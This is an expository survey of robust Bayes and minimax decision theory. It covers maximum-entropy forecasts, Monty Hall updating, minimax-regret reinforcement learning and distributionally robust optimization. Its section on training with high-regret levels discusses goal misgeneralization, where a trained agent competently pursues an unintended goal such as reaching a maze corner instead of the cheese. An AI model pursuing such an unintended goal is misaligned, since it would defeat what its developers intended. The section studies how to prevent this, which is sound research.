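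A robust agent can instead guess 3, 4, 5 and 6 with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. If the die lands on *x*, the chance that the guess is right is 0.1(*x* − 2) for faces 2 to 6. For face 1 the chance is zero, which is higher than the −0.1 the formula gives. For any die with a mean of 4.5, the average chance of being right is therefore at least 0.1(4.5 − 2) = 0.25. No strategy can guarantee more, because no guess has more than a 0.25 chance of being right on the maximum-entropy die.

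The trouble arises when several acts tie for the lowest expected loss under P\*, the distribution that maximizes H. Their expected losses can respond very differently to a change of model, and maximizing H doesn't determine which act or mixture of acts is safe. Grünwald and Dawid prove that any Bayes act against P\* is robust if H is differentiable there in the relevant directions, meaning that it has a smooth peak rather than a corner. With the Brier score, or with logarithmic loss and finitely many states, the best forecast against P\* is unique, so choosing it is safe whenever a saddle point exists.

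Even under logarithmic loss, a Bayes act may not be robust when the quantity is continuous and the forecast is a density curve. Suppose the agent knows only that the mean is 0 and the variance is 1. The robust forecast is the normal density. Halving that density at exactly −1 and +1 gives a forecast that is still a Bayes act against the normal distribution, because a normal quantity has zero probability of equaling either value. But Γ also contains the model that puts half its probability on each of these points, and under that model the altered forecast's loss is log 2 higher than the original's.

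### An agent whose model may be wrong

In this invented example, an agent's model is wrong with unknown probability *p*. Act A relies on the model, act B assumes it is wrong, and a safe act has the same loss either way.

| Act | Loss if the model is right | Loss if the model is wrong | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 10*p* |
| B | 4 | 0 | 4 − 4*p* |
| Safe | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Suppose *p* could be anything from 0 to 1. Shannon entropy is largest at *p* = 0.5, where the expected losses are 5 for A, 2 for B and 2.5 for the safe act. An agent that acted on this distribution would choose B and lose 4 if the model were right.

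The generalized entropy is the lowest of the three expected losses. It rises to 2.5 at *p* = 0.25, stays there until *p* = 0.375, and then falls. Between those two values the safe act is the only Bayes act, and it never loses more than 2.5. Shannon entropy instead peaks at an even chance, because it measures how hard it is to forecast whether the model is right. An even chance is not the hardest case for an agent choosing between these acts, because B does well there.

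If the safe act is unavailable, A and B tie at *p* = 2/7, where each has an expected loss of 20/7, or about 2.86. Always playing A risks a loss of 10 and always playing B risks 4. The agent can do better by playing A with probability *q*, chosen so that its expected loss is the same whether the model is right or wrong. This requires 4(1 − *q*) = 10*q*, so *q* = 2/7, and the worst expected loss is 20/7. (*p* and *q* are equal here only because A and B both lose nothing in the state that suits them.)

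The answer also changes if the agent knows an upper limit on *p*.

| Upper limit on *p* | Best act at maximum Shannon entropy | Its worst expected loss | Robust Bayes act | Its worst expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | A | 1 | A | 1 |
| 0.3 | Safe | 2.5 | Safe | 2.5 |
| 0.4 | B | 4 | Safe | 2.5 |
| 1 | B | 4 | Safe | 2.5 |

With good evidence that the model is wrong at most 10% of the time, the robust agent relies on it. Its caution also depends on the losses. If A's loss were only 3 when the model was wrong, the agent would never use the safe act, even with no limit on *p*. It would play A with probability 4/7 and B otherwise, for a worst expected loss of about 1.7. So maximizing entropy doesn't make an agent cautious by itself, and maximizing the wrong entropy can lead it to choose a gamble like B.

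The theorem does not show that an agent ought to prepare for the worst. Grünwald and Dawid take a "philosophically neutral stance" on this question and describe their aim as mathematical unification.

### Learning from a message: the Monty Hall problem

Worst-case reasoning can also give a rule for updating probabilities. Van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues (2016), in *Robust probability updating*, consider an agent that receives a true message without knowing how the sender chose it. Their best-known case is the Monty Hall problem. A car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors, with goats behind the other two. The contestant picks a door, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other doors to reveal a goat. If the car is behind the contestant's door, the host can open either of the others, and the contestant doesn't know how the host chooses between them.

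Suppose the contestant picks door 2 and the host opens door 3. The probability that the car is behind door 2 is now 1/2 if the host always opens door 3 when the car is there, and 0 if the host always opens door 1 in that case. Other habits give probabilities in between, and the model set contains one model for each habit.

For both logarithmic loss and the Brier score, the robust forecast gives the contestant's own door a probability of 1/3 and the other closed door 2/3. Its expected logarithmic loss is (1/3) ln 3 + (2/3) ln 1.5, or about 0.637. The host's habit doesn't change this expected loss, because the car is behind the chosen door a third of the time whatever the habit is. A contestant who thinks the two closed doors are equally likely always loses ln 2, or about 0.693. If the contestant only has to pick a door, the robust act is to switch, which wins two thirds of the time.

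The contestant must adopt this plan before the host opens a door. A contestant who waits until door 3 is open, and then guards against every probability from 0 to 1/2 for door 2, ends up with the maximum-entropy value of 1/2, which is a worse forecast. Planning ahead helps because a hosting habit that makes door 2 likelier when the host opens door 3 makes it less likely when the host opens door 1.

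The same reasoning applies to a fair die when someone reports either that the result is between 1 and 4 or that it is between 3 and 6. After the first report, the robust forecast under logarithmic loss gives 1 and 2 a probability of 1/3 each, and 3 and 4 a probability of 1/6 each. It doesn't give all four faces 1/4 because a 3 or a 4 could also have led to the other report. In this example, as in the Monty Hall problem, when the sender uses the strategy that is hardest for the forecaster, a given outcome has the same probability after every message that leaves it possible.

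The forecast can still depend on the loss. Van Ommen and colleagues change the Monty Hall problem by splitting door 3 into two doors, each with a 1/6 chance of hiding the car. The host opens either door 1 or both of the new doors. Under logarithmic loss, the contestant's door has probability 1/3 whichever doors the host opens. Under the Brier score, that probability is about 0.38 if the host opens the two new doors and 0.28 if the host opens door 1.

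They also work out when this cannot happen. Their theorem covers loss functions that treat all outcomes alike and have a finite, continuous entropy. It assumes that no message is a narrower version of another and that the problem doesn't split into separate parts. The sender's hardest strategy is then the same for all these loss functions, whatever the initial probabilities, if and only if the messages have one of two structures:

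- Every message leaves exactly two outcomes possible.
- The messages form a matroid, meaning that they obey an exchange rule. Take any two messages and remove from the first an outcome that the second lacks. It must then be possible to add an outcome found only in the second and obtain another permitted message. This always holds if each message rules out exactly one outcome.

The original Monty Hall problem has both structures, which helps explain why people can discuss its probabilities without mentioning a loss function. The four-door version has neither structure.

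A gambler who bets repeatedly and reinvests everything should use the robust forecast for logarithmic loss, whatever odds are offered. The gambler knows the initial probability of each outcome, so changing the odds changes the expected growth of capital by the same amount for every betting strategy and every habit of the host. For Jaynes's die, those probabilities were unknown, so the odds could affect which bet was safest.

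Randomizing can still reduce the worst-case loss. Suppose the host may name any pair of doors that includes the one with the car, and the contestant must guess which of the two it is. A contestant who tosses a coin is wrong half the time. Van Ommen and colleagues show that for any plan that fixes one guess for each pair, the host has a strategy that makes the contestant wrong at least two thirds of the time.

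They admit that senders rarely try to be as unhelpful as possible, but argue that the robust answer amounts to adopting a particular prior over the sender's habits. In the Monty Hall problem, this prior corresponds to a host who picks either door with equal probability when he has a choice, which many Bayesians would assume anyway. Here the rule passes I. J. Good's test, which requires the least favourable prior to be reasonable.

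### From probabilities to matrices

Wu and Farnia extend the theorem to density matrices, which are symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues are non-negative and sum to 1. In machine learning, such a matrix can describe a collection of images. A kernel matrix lists the similarity between every pair of images, with each image having a similarity of 1 to itself. Dividing the kernel matrix by the number of images gives a density matrix, whose von Neumann entropy is the Shannon entropy of its eigenvalues. This entropy is 0 for *n* identical images, because one eigenvalue is 1 and the rest are 0, and log *n* for *n* images with no similarity to each other, because every eigenvalue is 1/*n*.

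Their theorem requires the set of possible matrices and the set of acts to be convex, closed and bounded. The loss must be continuous, linear in the unknown matrix (apart from a constant) and convex in the act. Convexity in the act takes the place of randomization, because an act halfway between two others does at least as well as a coin toss between them. The proof applies Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to each side's best replies to find a pair in which each choice is a best reply to the other. That pair is a saddle point, and the rest of the argument is the same as before.

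For von Neumann entropy, the agent announces a matrix σ and loses −Tr(ρ log σ) if the true matrix is ρ, where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Wu and Farnia keep the eigenvalues of σ above a small positive bound so that this loss stays finite. The loss splits into entropy and divergence as ordinary logarithmic loss does, so the maximum-entropy matrix is the robust choice.

Wu and Farnia try the principle on two problems. In the first, four pretrained image models each produce a kernel matrix, and Wu and Farnia choose the weights that give the average of these matrices the largest von Neumann entropy. They then use the same weights to combine the models' descriptions of each image and train a linear classifier on the result.

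| Dataset | Accuracy with the best single model | Accuracy with the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 81.8% | 85.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 89.9% | 91.5% |
| Describable Textures | 80.3% | 82.5% |
| FGVC Aircraft | 60.7% | 65.1% |

The mixture is better on all four datasets, but the theorem doesn't explain why. Wu and Farnia choose the weights themselves, so there is no unknown matrix to guard against, and the theorem doesn't cover classification accuracy. They also compare the mixture only with single models, so their results don't show whether equal weights would have done just as well.

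The second problem fits the theorem better. Wu and Farnia hide 90% of the similarities between different images and fill them in with the matrix of greatest entropy that agrees with the rest. The hidden entries really are unknown, and the set of possible completions is convex. For ease of computation, the main experiments use a different entropy, −log of the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is equivalent to maximizing the matrix counterpart of the Brier entropy. The completed matrices recover meaningful groups of animal faces and handwritten digits, and von Neumann entropy gives comparable results on the animal faces. The worst-case guarantee applies to the loss on the matrix, not the grouping. A guarantee about the grouping would require starting from a loss function for grouping errors, which might lead to a different maximum-entropy completion.

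## A learning agent that does not know its environment

In the examples so far, the agent made a single choice or repeated the same one. A learning agent makes a series of choices, and it can learn from the early ones which later ones are best. Grünwald and Dawid's theorem can still apply if we treat a complete plan of action as the single act.

Such a problem is usually described as a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, the agent is in one of several states, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. The state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. The agent's payoff is its total reward over T steps. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, and an adaptive policy can use everything the agent has observed so far.

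An agent may not know which of several MDPs it faces. These environments correspond to the wet and dry seasons, and policies correspond to crops. Each model in Γ is a prior distribution β over environments. Its generalized entropy H(β) is the expected loss of the best adaptive policy when Nature draws the environment from β, and the least favourable prior is the one with the largest H. *Generalised Entropy MDPs and Minimax Regret* (Androulakis and Dimitrakakis, 2014) set up the problem this way, and *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023) developed it further.

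### Whether to try the unknown arm

A bandit problem is an MDP with only one state. In each round, the agent pulls one of several arms, as on a row of slot machines, and receives a payoff. In this invented example, arm 1 always pays 0.5. Arm 2 always pays 1 in environment A and always pays 0 in environment B, so a single pull reveals which environment the agent is in. With nine rounds, the two policies worth considering give these totals:

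| Policy | Payoff in A | Payoff in B | Regret in A | Regret in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never try arm 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Try arm 2 first, then use the better arm | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0.5 |

An agent that maximizes its guaranteed payoff never tries arm 2, because that could reduce its total from 4.5 to 4. Even with a million rounds, it would give up a possible gain of 500,000 to avoid a possible loss of 0.5.

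An agent that minimizes its worst-case regret behaves differently. Suppose it tries arm 2 in the first round with probability *q* and otherwise never tries it. (Delaying the trial would only add to the regret in A.) Its expected regret is (1 − *q*)T/2 in A and *q*/2 in B. These are equal when *q* = T/(T + 1), which gives a worst-case regret of T/(2(T + 1)). For nine rounds, the agent tries arm 2 with probability 0.9 and has a worst-case regret of 0.45.

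The least favourable prior gives the same value. If A has probability *w*, the expected regret is *w*T/2 for never trying arm 2 and (1 − *w*)/2 for trying it first. H is the smaller of these two regrets and is largest where they are equal, at *w* = 1/(T + 1), which is 10% for nine rounds.

This prior is also least favourable for an agent concerned with payoff, as is any prior that gives A a lower probability. At *w* = 1/(T + 1), trying arm 2 and ignoring it are equally good on average, and the two rules break the tie differently. I. J. Good's test uses only the least favourable prior, so it cannot fully distinguish the two rules here.

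The rules differ because regret counts a missed opportunity as a loss. Under the payoff rule, the agent prepares only for B, where it has nothing to gain by learning. It would still learn under this rule if one arm paid 1, the other paid 0, and it didn't know which was which. Under either rule, it would try an arm and switch if the arm paid nothing. The best possible payoff is then the same in both environments, so minimizing regret and maximizing guaranteed payoff are equivalent. An agent following the payoff rule stops learning when it has a safe option that gives it no information about its environment.

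Regret also has a weakness, because it treats a missed gain and an actual loss alike. Suppose that pulling arm 2 in environment B breaks the machine, so the agent earns nothing afterward. Ignoring arm 2 has a regret of T/2 in A, and trying it in the first round now has a regret of T/2 in B. The lowest possible worst-case regret is T/4, which the agent can achieve by tossing a fair coin to decide whether to try arm 2 in the first round. Every policy that achieves this minimum risks breaking the machine in B.

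In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) criticize theoretical results that compare an agent only with the best possible performance, because such comparisons cannot distinguish a merely suboptimal outcome from a harmful one. As a baseline, they propose the value people would get if they didn't deploy the agent. If people were already pulling arm 1 themselves, an agent that ignored arm 2 in A would match the baseline, while one that broke the machine in B would fall far below it. Both agents would have a regret of T/2.

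### When a saddle point exists

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the agent's problem and Nature's have the same value, for both payoff and regret, if there are finitely many environments, states and actions, the rewards are known and the number of steps is fixed. There are then finitely many deterministic policies, and every randomized policy is equivalent to a lottery over them, so von Neumann's minimax theorem applies. The number of deterministic policies can still be enormous. With five states, two actions and five steps from a known starting state, a deterministic policy must choose an action for each of 781 possible sequences of states, so there are 2^781 such policies.

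Regret here is the shortfall relative to a policy that knows the environment. Androulakis and Dimitrakakis also consider the shortfall relative to the best policy for an agent that knows only the prior. The theorem fails for that loss unless some policy is optimal in every environment. The best policy for a given prior has no shortfall by definition, so H is zero for every prior, but the worst-case shortfall of every policy is positive.

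Payoff also fails as a criterion when payoffs can't be negative and Γ contains every prior, because Nature can then choose an environment where every policy has zero payoff. All policies have the same worst case, so the rule can't distinguish between them. Kleine Buening and colleagues use regret for this reason, since every policy has zero regret in such an environment. Androulakis and Dimitrakakis suggest narrowing Γ by requiring the prior to match an observed average, such as the average time an agent spends in each state, much as Jaynes's die had to match a mean of 4.5.

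### Computing the policies

Androulakis and Dimitrakakis adapt a method in which the agent and Nature play the game repeatedly. Every policy starts with the same weight, and the agent picks one with probability proportional to its weight. Nature responds with the prior that gives this mixture the lowest expected payoff. The agent then shifts weight towards the policies that do best under that prior.

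With N policies and payoffs between −1 and 1, the agent's average payoff after K rounds is at most 2√(ln N / K) below that of the best fixed mixture, apart from errors in estimating payoffs. For 1,000 policies and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 0.05. But the method needs a list of policies, and Androulakis and Dimitrakakis concluded that there was no useful procedure for larger problems.

Kleine Buening and colleagues offer two alternatives. The first, gradient descent-ascent, alternates between adjusting the policy to reduce its expected regret and shifting the prior towards environments where that regret is high. With finitely many environments, it provably approaches a point where small changes to the policy no longer help much, but the upper bound on the number of steps this takes grows with at least the tenth power of the horizon T.

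The other method narrows the region of priors that could be least favourable. It takes a prior near the middle of the region, finds the best policy for it and calculates that policy's regret in each environment. If the policy has a lower expected regret under another prior than under the middle one, H must be lower there too, so that other prior can be discarded. Each cut removes at least a third of the region with high probability, and 20 such cuts leave at most 0.03% of it. Each cut requires computing the best adaptive policy for a prior, which is feasible only for short problems.

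### Comparison with a uniform prior

A uniform prior has the largest Shannon entropy, which makes it a common default for an agent that wants to assume little. In the two-arm example, it does almost as well as the least favourable prior. An agent that thinks A and B are equally likely always tries arm 2. Its worst-case regret over nine rounds is 0.5, compared with 0.45 for the robust policy.

Kleine Buening and colleagues first looked for the least favourable prior in a bandit problem with two arms, where each arm pays 1 with an unknown probability and 0 otherwise. Each round counted 0.9 times as much as the one before. The prior they found for each arm's payoff probability was approximately a Beta(0.8, 0.8) distribution, which is slightly more concentrated near 0 and 1 than a uniform distribution. Under this prior, an arm's payoff probability has a 26% chance of being below 0.1 or above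 0.9, compared with 20% under the uniform prior. With more arms, or when later rounds count for more, the least favourable prior shifts towards middling values.

The next experiment used five sets of 16 randomly generated environments, each lasting five steps. The robust policy had a much lower worst-case regret than the best policy for a uniform prior. It could not have had a higher one, because the robust policy minimizes worst-case regret by definition. In a version with two environments, the robust policy was a mixture of two policies that tie at the least favourable prior, as in the two-arm example.

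Their last experiment used an infinite set of environments with five states, two actions and 1,000 steps, for which nobody had proved that a saddle point exists. They found policies by gradient descent-ascent and tested them on six priors. The approximately robust policy did best overall. A co-author's thesis, *Priors and uncertainty in reinforcement learning* (Jorge, 2023), reports that, on priors between the uniform and the least favourable, the uniform-prior policy has the lower regret only very close to uniform. The robust policy's advantage in this small artificial task therefore did not depend on the worst case occurring.

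### Training on the levels with the most regret

Regret can also guide the training of an agent that can see which environment it is in but has not yet learned what to do there. Developers often train software agents on many computer-generated environments, called levels. The standard method, domain randomization, draws levels from a fixed distribution and maximizes the average payoff, so rare levels have little influence. In 2020, Michael Dennis and colleagues proposed a form of unsupervised environment design in which an adversary chooses the levels where the current policy has the most regret.

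*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to goal misgeneralization, in which an agent remains competent in new situations but pursues an unintended goal. Suppose a simulated mouse earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze, and the cheese is almost always in the top left corner. The mouse may learn to run to the corner instead of the cheese. A level is "distinguishing" if a policy can be optimal for the unintended goal but do badly on the intended one, as when the cheese is elsewhere.

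Their first theorem shows that a policy can have a nearly optimal average payoff and still pursue the unintended goal. Suppose payoffs run from 0 to 1, and training stops at some policy whose average payoff is within ε of the best possible. If at most a share ε of the training levels are distinguishing, this policy may pursue the unintended goal in every level, because it loses nothing in the other levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most ε. For example, if the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of mazes and ε is 2%, training can stop at a mouse that always runs to the corner.

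In their second theorem, they prove that if a policy's worst-case expected regret is within ε of the minimum, its expected payoff is within ε of the best possible for every distribution of levels, including the one it meets after training. They also prove the converse. Since the agent can see the level, a single policy could in principle be optimal in all of them, so the minimum worst-case regret is zero. The trained policy therefore has an expected regret of at most ε in any level.

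H is zero for every distribution of levels, so a fully trained agent has nothing to hedge against, unlike the agent in the two-arm example, which had to hedge because it couldn't tell A from B. Nature's role as adversary here is to find what the agent has not yet learned. The theorem is easy to prove because it assumes that training has already made regret small everywhere. It also assumes that the reward correctly distinguishes levels, and it covers only levels that the adversary could have chosen.

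An adversary that looked for low payoffs would be less useful, because it could keep choosing mazes where walls cut the mouse off from the cheese and every policy earns nothing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that maximizing worst-case payoff can produce goal misgeneralization when some levels allow only low payoffs.

They tested the theory in three maze games, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison.

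| Game | Intended goal | Unintended goal | Share at which domain randomization worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests with keys | Collect keys | About 10% |

The simpler of their two adversaries stores levels with high regret and replays them. The other, ACCEL, also makes random edits to the stored levels. They combined each adversary with two measures of regret. The exact measure requires an algorithm that solves the maze. The other estimates regret by comparing the agent's current payoff with the highest it has ever achieved in that level.

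In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods led to the intended goal when only 1% of levels were distinguishing. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three games when as few as one level in 100,000 was distinguishing. When the original distribution contained no distinguishing levels, ACCEL could still succeed if its edits could create them.

Estimated regret was less reliable. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomization. Most training levels had three keys and ten chests, while the distinguishing levels had ten keys and three chests. High payoffs are hard to reach by chance when there are few chests, so the agent's best past result can be far below what is possible. If the agent opens one chest in a level and has never opened more there, its estimated regret is zero even if it could have opened three, so the adversary doesn't choose that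 level when it should.

### What the guarantee leaves out

*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) notes that exact regret is intractable in complex environments because computing it requires the optimal policy, so the paper scores levels by "learnability" instead. This score favours levels that the agent solves sometimes but not reliably. *DiscoGen* (2026), which generates machine-learning research tasks for algorithm discovery, also uses a learnability-based method as the starting point for its environment-design tasks.

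Learnability is easier to measure than regret, but it could miss the levels that matter most for goal misgeneralization. A mouse that always runs to the corner never reaches cheese placed elsewhere, so levels with the cheese elsewhere would have low learnability despite high regret. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) keeps regret as the target and tries to estimate it more accurately. Under certain conditions on the rewards, an agent that reaches equilibrium with a regret-maximizing adversary can solve every solvable level.

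The guarantee also weakens if the agent can't see everything about the level. Suppose training includes the nine-round bandit problem, where a worst-case regret of 0.45 is unavoidable, and an easy maze where the agent could have no regret. A policy with a regret of 0.45 in the maze still minimizes worst-case regret, so the rule doesn't favor a policy with less regret there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a 2024 refinement by Beukman and colleagues, which would keep reducing regret in the other levels once the worst case can't be improved.

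Choosing different training levels does not help if none of the available levels separates the two goals. A lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows that if the intended and unintended goals have the same optimal policies throughout training but diverge elsewhere, training that selects only for capable performance on the intended goal may produce an agent that competently pursues the unintended one. In the mouse example, the two goals would have the same optimal policies in training if the cheese were in the corner of every maze the adversary could build. A mouse that pursued either goal optimally would then have zero regret in training, so the adversary could not tell the goals apart.

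## An agent with one approximate model: distributionally robust optimization

Many agents have a single model, estimated from records or learned in a simulator, and believe only that it is roughly right. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) turns that belief into a model set. The agent takes its model as a reference, P₀, and puts into Γ every distribution within a chosen distance of it. It then solves

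minimize over *a* the maximum of L(P, *a*) over all P with D(P, P₀) ≤ ε,

where D measures the distance and ε is the radius. Researchers call such a neighbourhood a ball or an ambiguity set. The rule is still the robust Bayes rule, but the agent now has to choose D and ε.

An invented example shows the effect of these choices, using two acts from the earlier case of an agent whose model may be wrong. A bold act loses 10 if a fault occurs and nothing otherwise, while a safe act always loses 2.5. The reference model gives a fault a 10% chance, so the bold act has an expected loss of 1, and an agent that trusted the model would choose it. A robust agent chooses it only if the chance of a fault is at most 25% under every model in the ball.

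### Three ways to measure distance

The KL ball contains every distribution P with KL(P‖P₀) ≤ ε. If P₀ gives a fault a 10% chance, the ball includes a distribution with a 25% chance once ε reaches 0.25 ln(0.25/0.1) + 0.75 ln(0.75/0.9), or about 0.092 nats.

The chi-squared ball uses Σ (P(*x*) − P₀(*x*))²/P₀(*x*), which some authors halve. It reaches 25% at a radius of ε = 0.15²/0.1 + 0.15²/0.9 = 0.25. As long as no probability would have to go below zero, the worst expected loss is the mean loss under P₀ plus √(ε × variance). The bold act has a mean loss of 1 and a variance of 9, so its worst expected loss is 1 + √(0.25 × 9) = 2.5.

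The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn P₀ into P. It requires a distance between states. If "fault" and "no fault" are one unit apart, moving 15 percentage points of probability from one to the other gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.15.

The KL and chi-squared measures are infinite if P gives any probability to something that P₀ rules out, so no finite radius protects the agent against outcomes its model excludes. This is a serious gap when P₀ is a list of past observations, because anything not yet observed has probability zero. A Wasserstein ball can include new outcomes. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* (2025) proposes that a good set should include outcomes the reference rules out, stay realistic, and leave a problem that a computer can solve, though the first two requirements are in tension.

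### The worst model in a KL ball

Finding the worst model looks hard, because the ball contains infinitely many distributions. For KL divergence, the search reduces to choosing a single number. Write ℓ(*x*) for the loss of the act in state *x*, and E₀ for an average under P₀. For any λ > 0, define the tilted model

P_λ(*x*) = P₀(*x*) e^(ℓ(*x*)/λ) / E₀[e^(ℓ/λ)].

It raises the probability of each state by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss there. The derivation has three steps.

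1. *Rewrite the expected loss.* Substituting the definition of P_λ into KL(P‖P_λ) and rearranging gives E_P[ℓ] = λ KL(P‖P₀) + λ log E₀[e^(ℓ/λ)] − λ KL(P‖P_λ).
2. *Bound it.* The last divergence is never negative, and KL(P‖P₀) is at most ε inside the ball. So E_P[ℓ] ≤ λε + λ log E₀[e^(ℓ/λ)], whatever λ is.
3. *Reach the bound.* Choose λ so that P_λ lies exactly on the edge of the ball. With P = P_λ, both inequalities become equalities.

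The worst expected loss within radius ε is therefore

minimum over λ > 0 of λε + λ log E₀[exp(ℓ/λ)].

(If the ball is large enough to contain a model in which the worst outcome is certain, the worst expected loss is the largest loss, which the formula approaches as λ falls to zero.) The agent only needs to compute averages under its own model, which it can estimate by sampling, and it can minimize over λ and the act together.

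For the bold act, a 25% chance of a fault means odds of 1 to 3, compared with 1 to 9 under the reference model. The tilt must triple the odds, so e^(10/λ) = 3 and λ is about 9.10. The formula then gives 9.10 × (0.0923 + ln 1.2) = 2.5, as it should.

| Highest chance of a fault in the ball | KL radius | Chi-squared radius | Worst expected loss of the bold act | Robust act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 1 | Bold |
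| 15% | 0.012 | 0.028 | 1.5 | Bold |
| 20% | 0.044 | 0.111 | 2 | Bold |
| 25% | 0.092 | 0.25 | 2.5 | Either |
| 50% | 0.511 | 1.78 | 5 | Safe |
| 100% | 2.303 | 9 | 10 | Safe |

### The same answer from maximum entropy

KL divergence is convex, so a mixture of two models in a KL ball is also in the ball. With finitely many states and acts, the remaining conditions of Grünwald and Dawid's theorem hold. The agent can therefore look in the ball for the model with the greatest generalized entropy.

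Here H(*p*) is the smaller of 10*p* and 2.5. If the ball stops at 20%, H is largest there, and the bold act is best. If the ball extends to 50%, H reaches 2.5 at 25% and stays there. Both acts are Bayes acts at 25%, but only the safe one is robust, so the agent must again choose carefully between tied acts.

The theorem is less helpful in much of machine learning, where the act is often a setting of a neural network's parameters and developers want one network rather than a random choice among several. Unless the loss is convex in the parameters, the worst-case expected loss of the best single network can exceed the maximum entropy.

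Hansen and Sargent recommend inspecting the worst-case model, in the spirit of I. J. Good's test. They regard the model as a way to find a robust decision, not as what the agent believes. In the example, this means asking whether the chance of a fault could really be 25%.

### A penalty instead of a radius

Hansen and Sargent's own work in economics mostly uses a softer version. Nature may choose any model but pays λ for each nat of divergence from the reference. The agent minimizes

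maximum over P of {L(P, *a*) − λ KL(P‖P₀)} = λ log E₀[exp(ℓ/λ)].

This is the second term of the formula for the ball, with λ now fixed in advance. A very large λ gives ordinary expected loss, and a λ near zero gives the largest possible loss. (The charge here is for changing the model; other methods charge a policy for leaving a baseline.)

For any one act, each radius corresponds to some λ, but the radius and penalty rules can choose different acts. The bold act is on the boundary of the ball problem at λ = 9.10. With a penalty weight of 9.10, its score is only 9.10 × ln 1.2 = 1.66, because the agent subtracts Nature's penalty. An agent that cannot randomize keeps choosing the bold act until λ falls to about 4.9. One that can randomize mixes in the safe act once λ drops below 9.10, playing the bold act with probability λ/9.10. Under a hard radius, mixing doesn't help in this example.

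The two agents also respond differently to higher stakes. If every loss is multiplied by ten, the agent with a fixed radius chooses as before, but the agent with λ = 9.10 switches to the safe act, because it now scores the bold act at about 79 and the safe act at 25. Under a fixed penalty, the agent trusts its model less as the stakes rise, whereas under a fixed radius its trust doesn't depend on the stakes.

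QuantEcon's *Robustness* describes robust control, the version for decisions over time. A decision maker steers a system disturbed by random shocks, with costs that are quadratic in the state and the control. In the reference model, the shocks are normal with mean zero. In the worst case they are still normal, but with a larger variance and a mean that depends on the current state and pushes the system in a costly direction.

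If the penalty λ is too low, the agent cannot use the rule to choose an action. Hansen and Sargent give the example of forecasting a normal quantity when the loss is half the squared error. If the variance is 1 and λ is 2, the best forecast is still the mean, and its penalized worst-case loss is about 0.69, compared with an ordinary expected loss of 0.5. If λ is 1 or less, every forecast has an infinite worst-case loss, so the rule cannot rank them.

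### Setting the radius from data

With independent observations, sample size gives a natural radius. Suppose the agent has used the bold act *n* times and takes the observed frequency of faults as its reference. By Wilks's theorem, 2*n* times the divergence between the observed frequencies and the true probabilities stays below 3.84 about 95% of the time in large samples, which suggests a radius of 1.92/*n*.

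After 2 faults in 20 uses, the radius is 0.096, just past the switch, so the agent plays safe. After 10 faults in 100 uses, the radius is 0.019 and the highest fault probability in the ball is about 16%, so the agent is bold. Strictly, the theorem uses the divergence in the reverse order, but that changes neither choice. More detailed models need more data because the radius is larger for the same number of uses. With 11 possible outcomes instead of two, it is about 9.2/*n*.

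Such a radius protects against sampling error, but not if next year's faults have a new cause. Lanzani (2025) similarly notes in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* that Wilks's theorem describes the test statistic only when the agent's family of models contains the truth.

A set of models can also be built from forecasts that have passed some test of accuracy. Full calibration, as in the earlier example of rain forecasts, is hard to achieve when there are many possible outcomes. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) lets Γ contain every distribution consistent with a weaker guarantee and finds the robust act. One such guarantee is "decision calibration", which roughly requires forecasts to be right on average among the cases that lead to the same decision. Under this guarantee, the robust policy is to act as if the forecast were correct.

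As with the robust forecast for Jaynes's die, the average loss from trusting the forecasts is the same under every model that fits the guarantee, and the forecasts are exactly right under one of those models. A worst-case agent therefore has no reason to hedge, even though individual forecasts may be wrong.

### Acting on a prediction set

Conformal prediction starts from a list of plausible outcomes instead of a distribution. A developer takes any predictive model and uses past cases with known outcomes to tune a threshold so that the lists contain the true outcome in, say, 95% of cases. The guarantee then holds for new cases if they are exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that the order of the cases carries no information. It is an average over all cases, so coverage may be poor for some kinds of patient.

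In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) argue that such sets suit an agent that cares about value at risk, here the payoff it can count on with 95% probability. Its robust policy is the max-min choice, the act whose worst payoff over the outcomes in the set is highest. They also prove that this agent loses nothing by using sets, because even if it knew the full distribution, its best policy would be a max-min choice over some suitably designed set. In their tests on medical diagnosis and recommendations, sets designed this way gave higher utility at each chosen level of risk than existing conformal methods.

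An agent that cares about expected loss cannot ignore the other 5%. For such an agent, Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, let Γ contain every distribution that gives the set a probability of at least 1 − α. Nature's best reply is to put 1 − α on the worst outcome inside the set and α on the worst outcome outside, if that one is worse still. The worst expected loss is therefore

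worst loss inside + α × (worst loss outside − worst loss inside),

where the second term drops out if it is negative.

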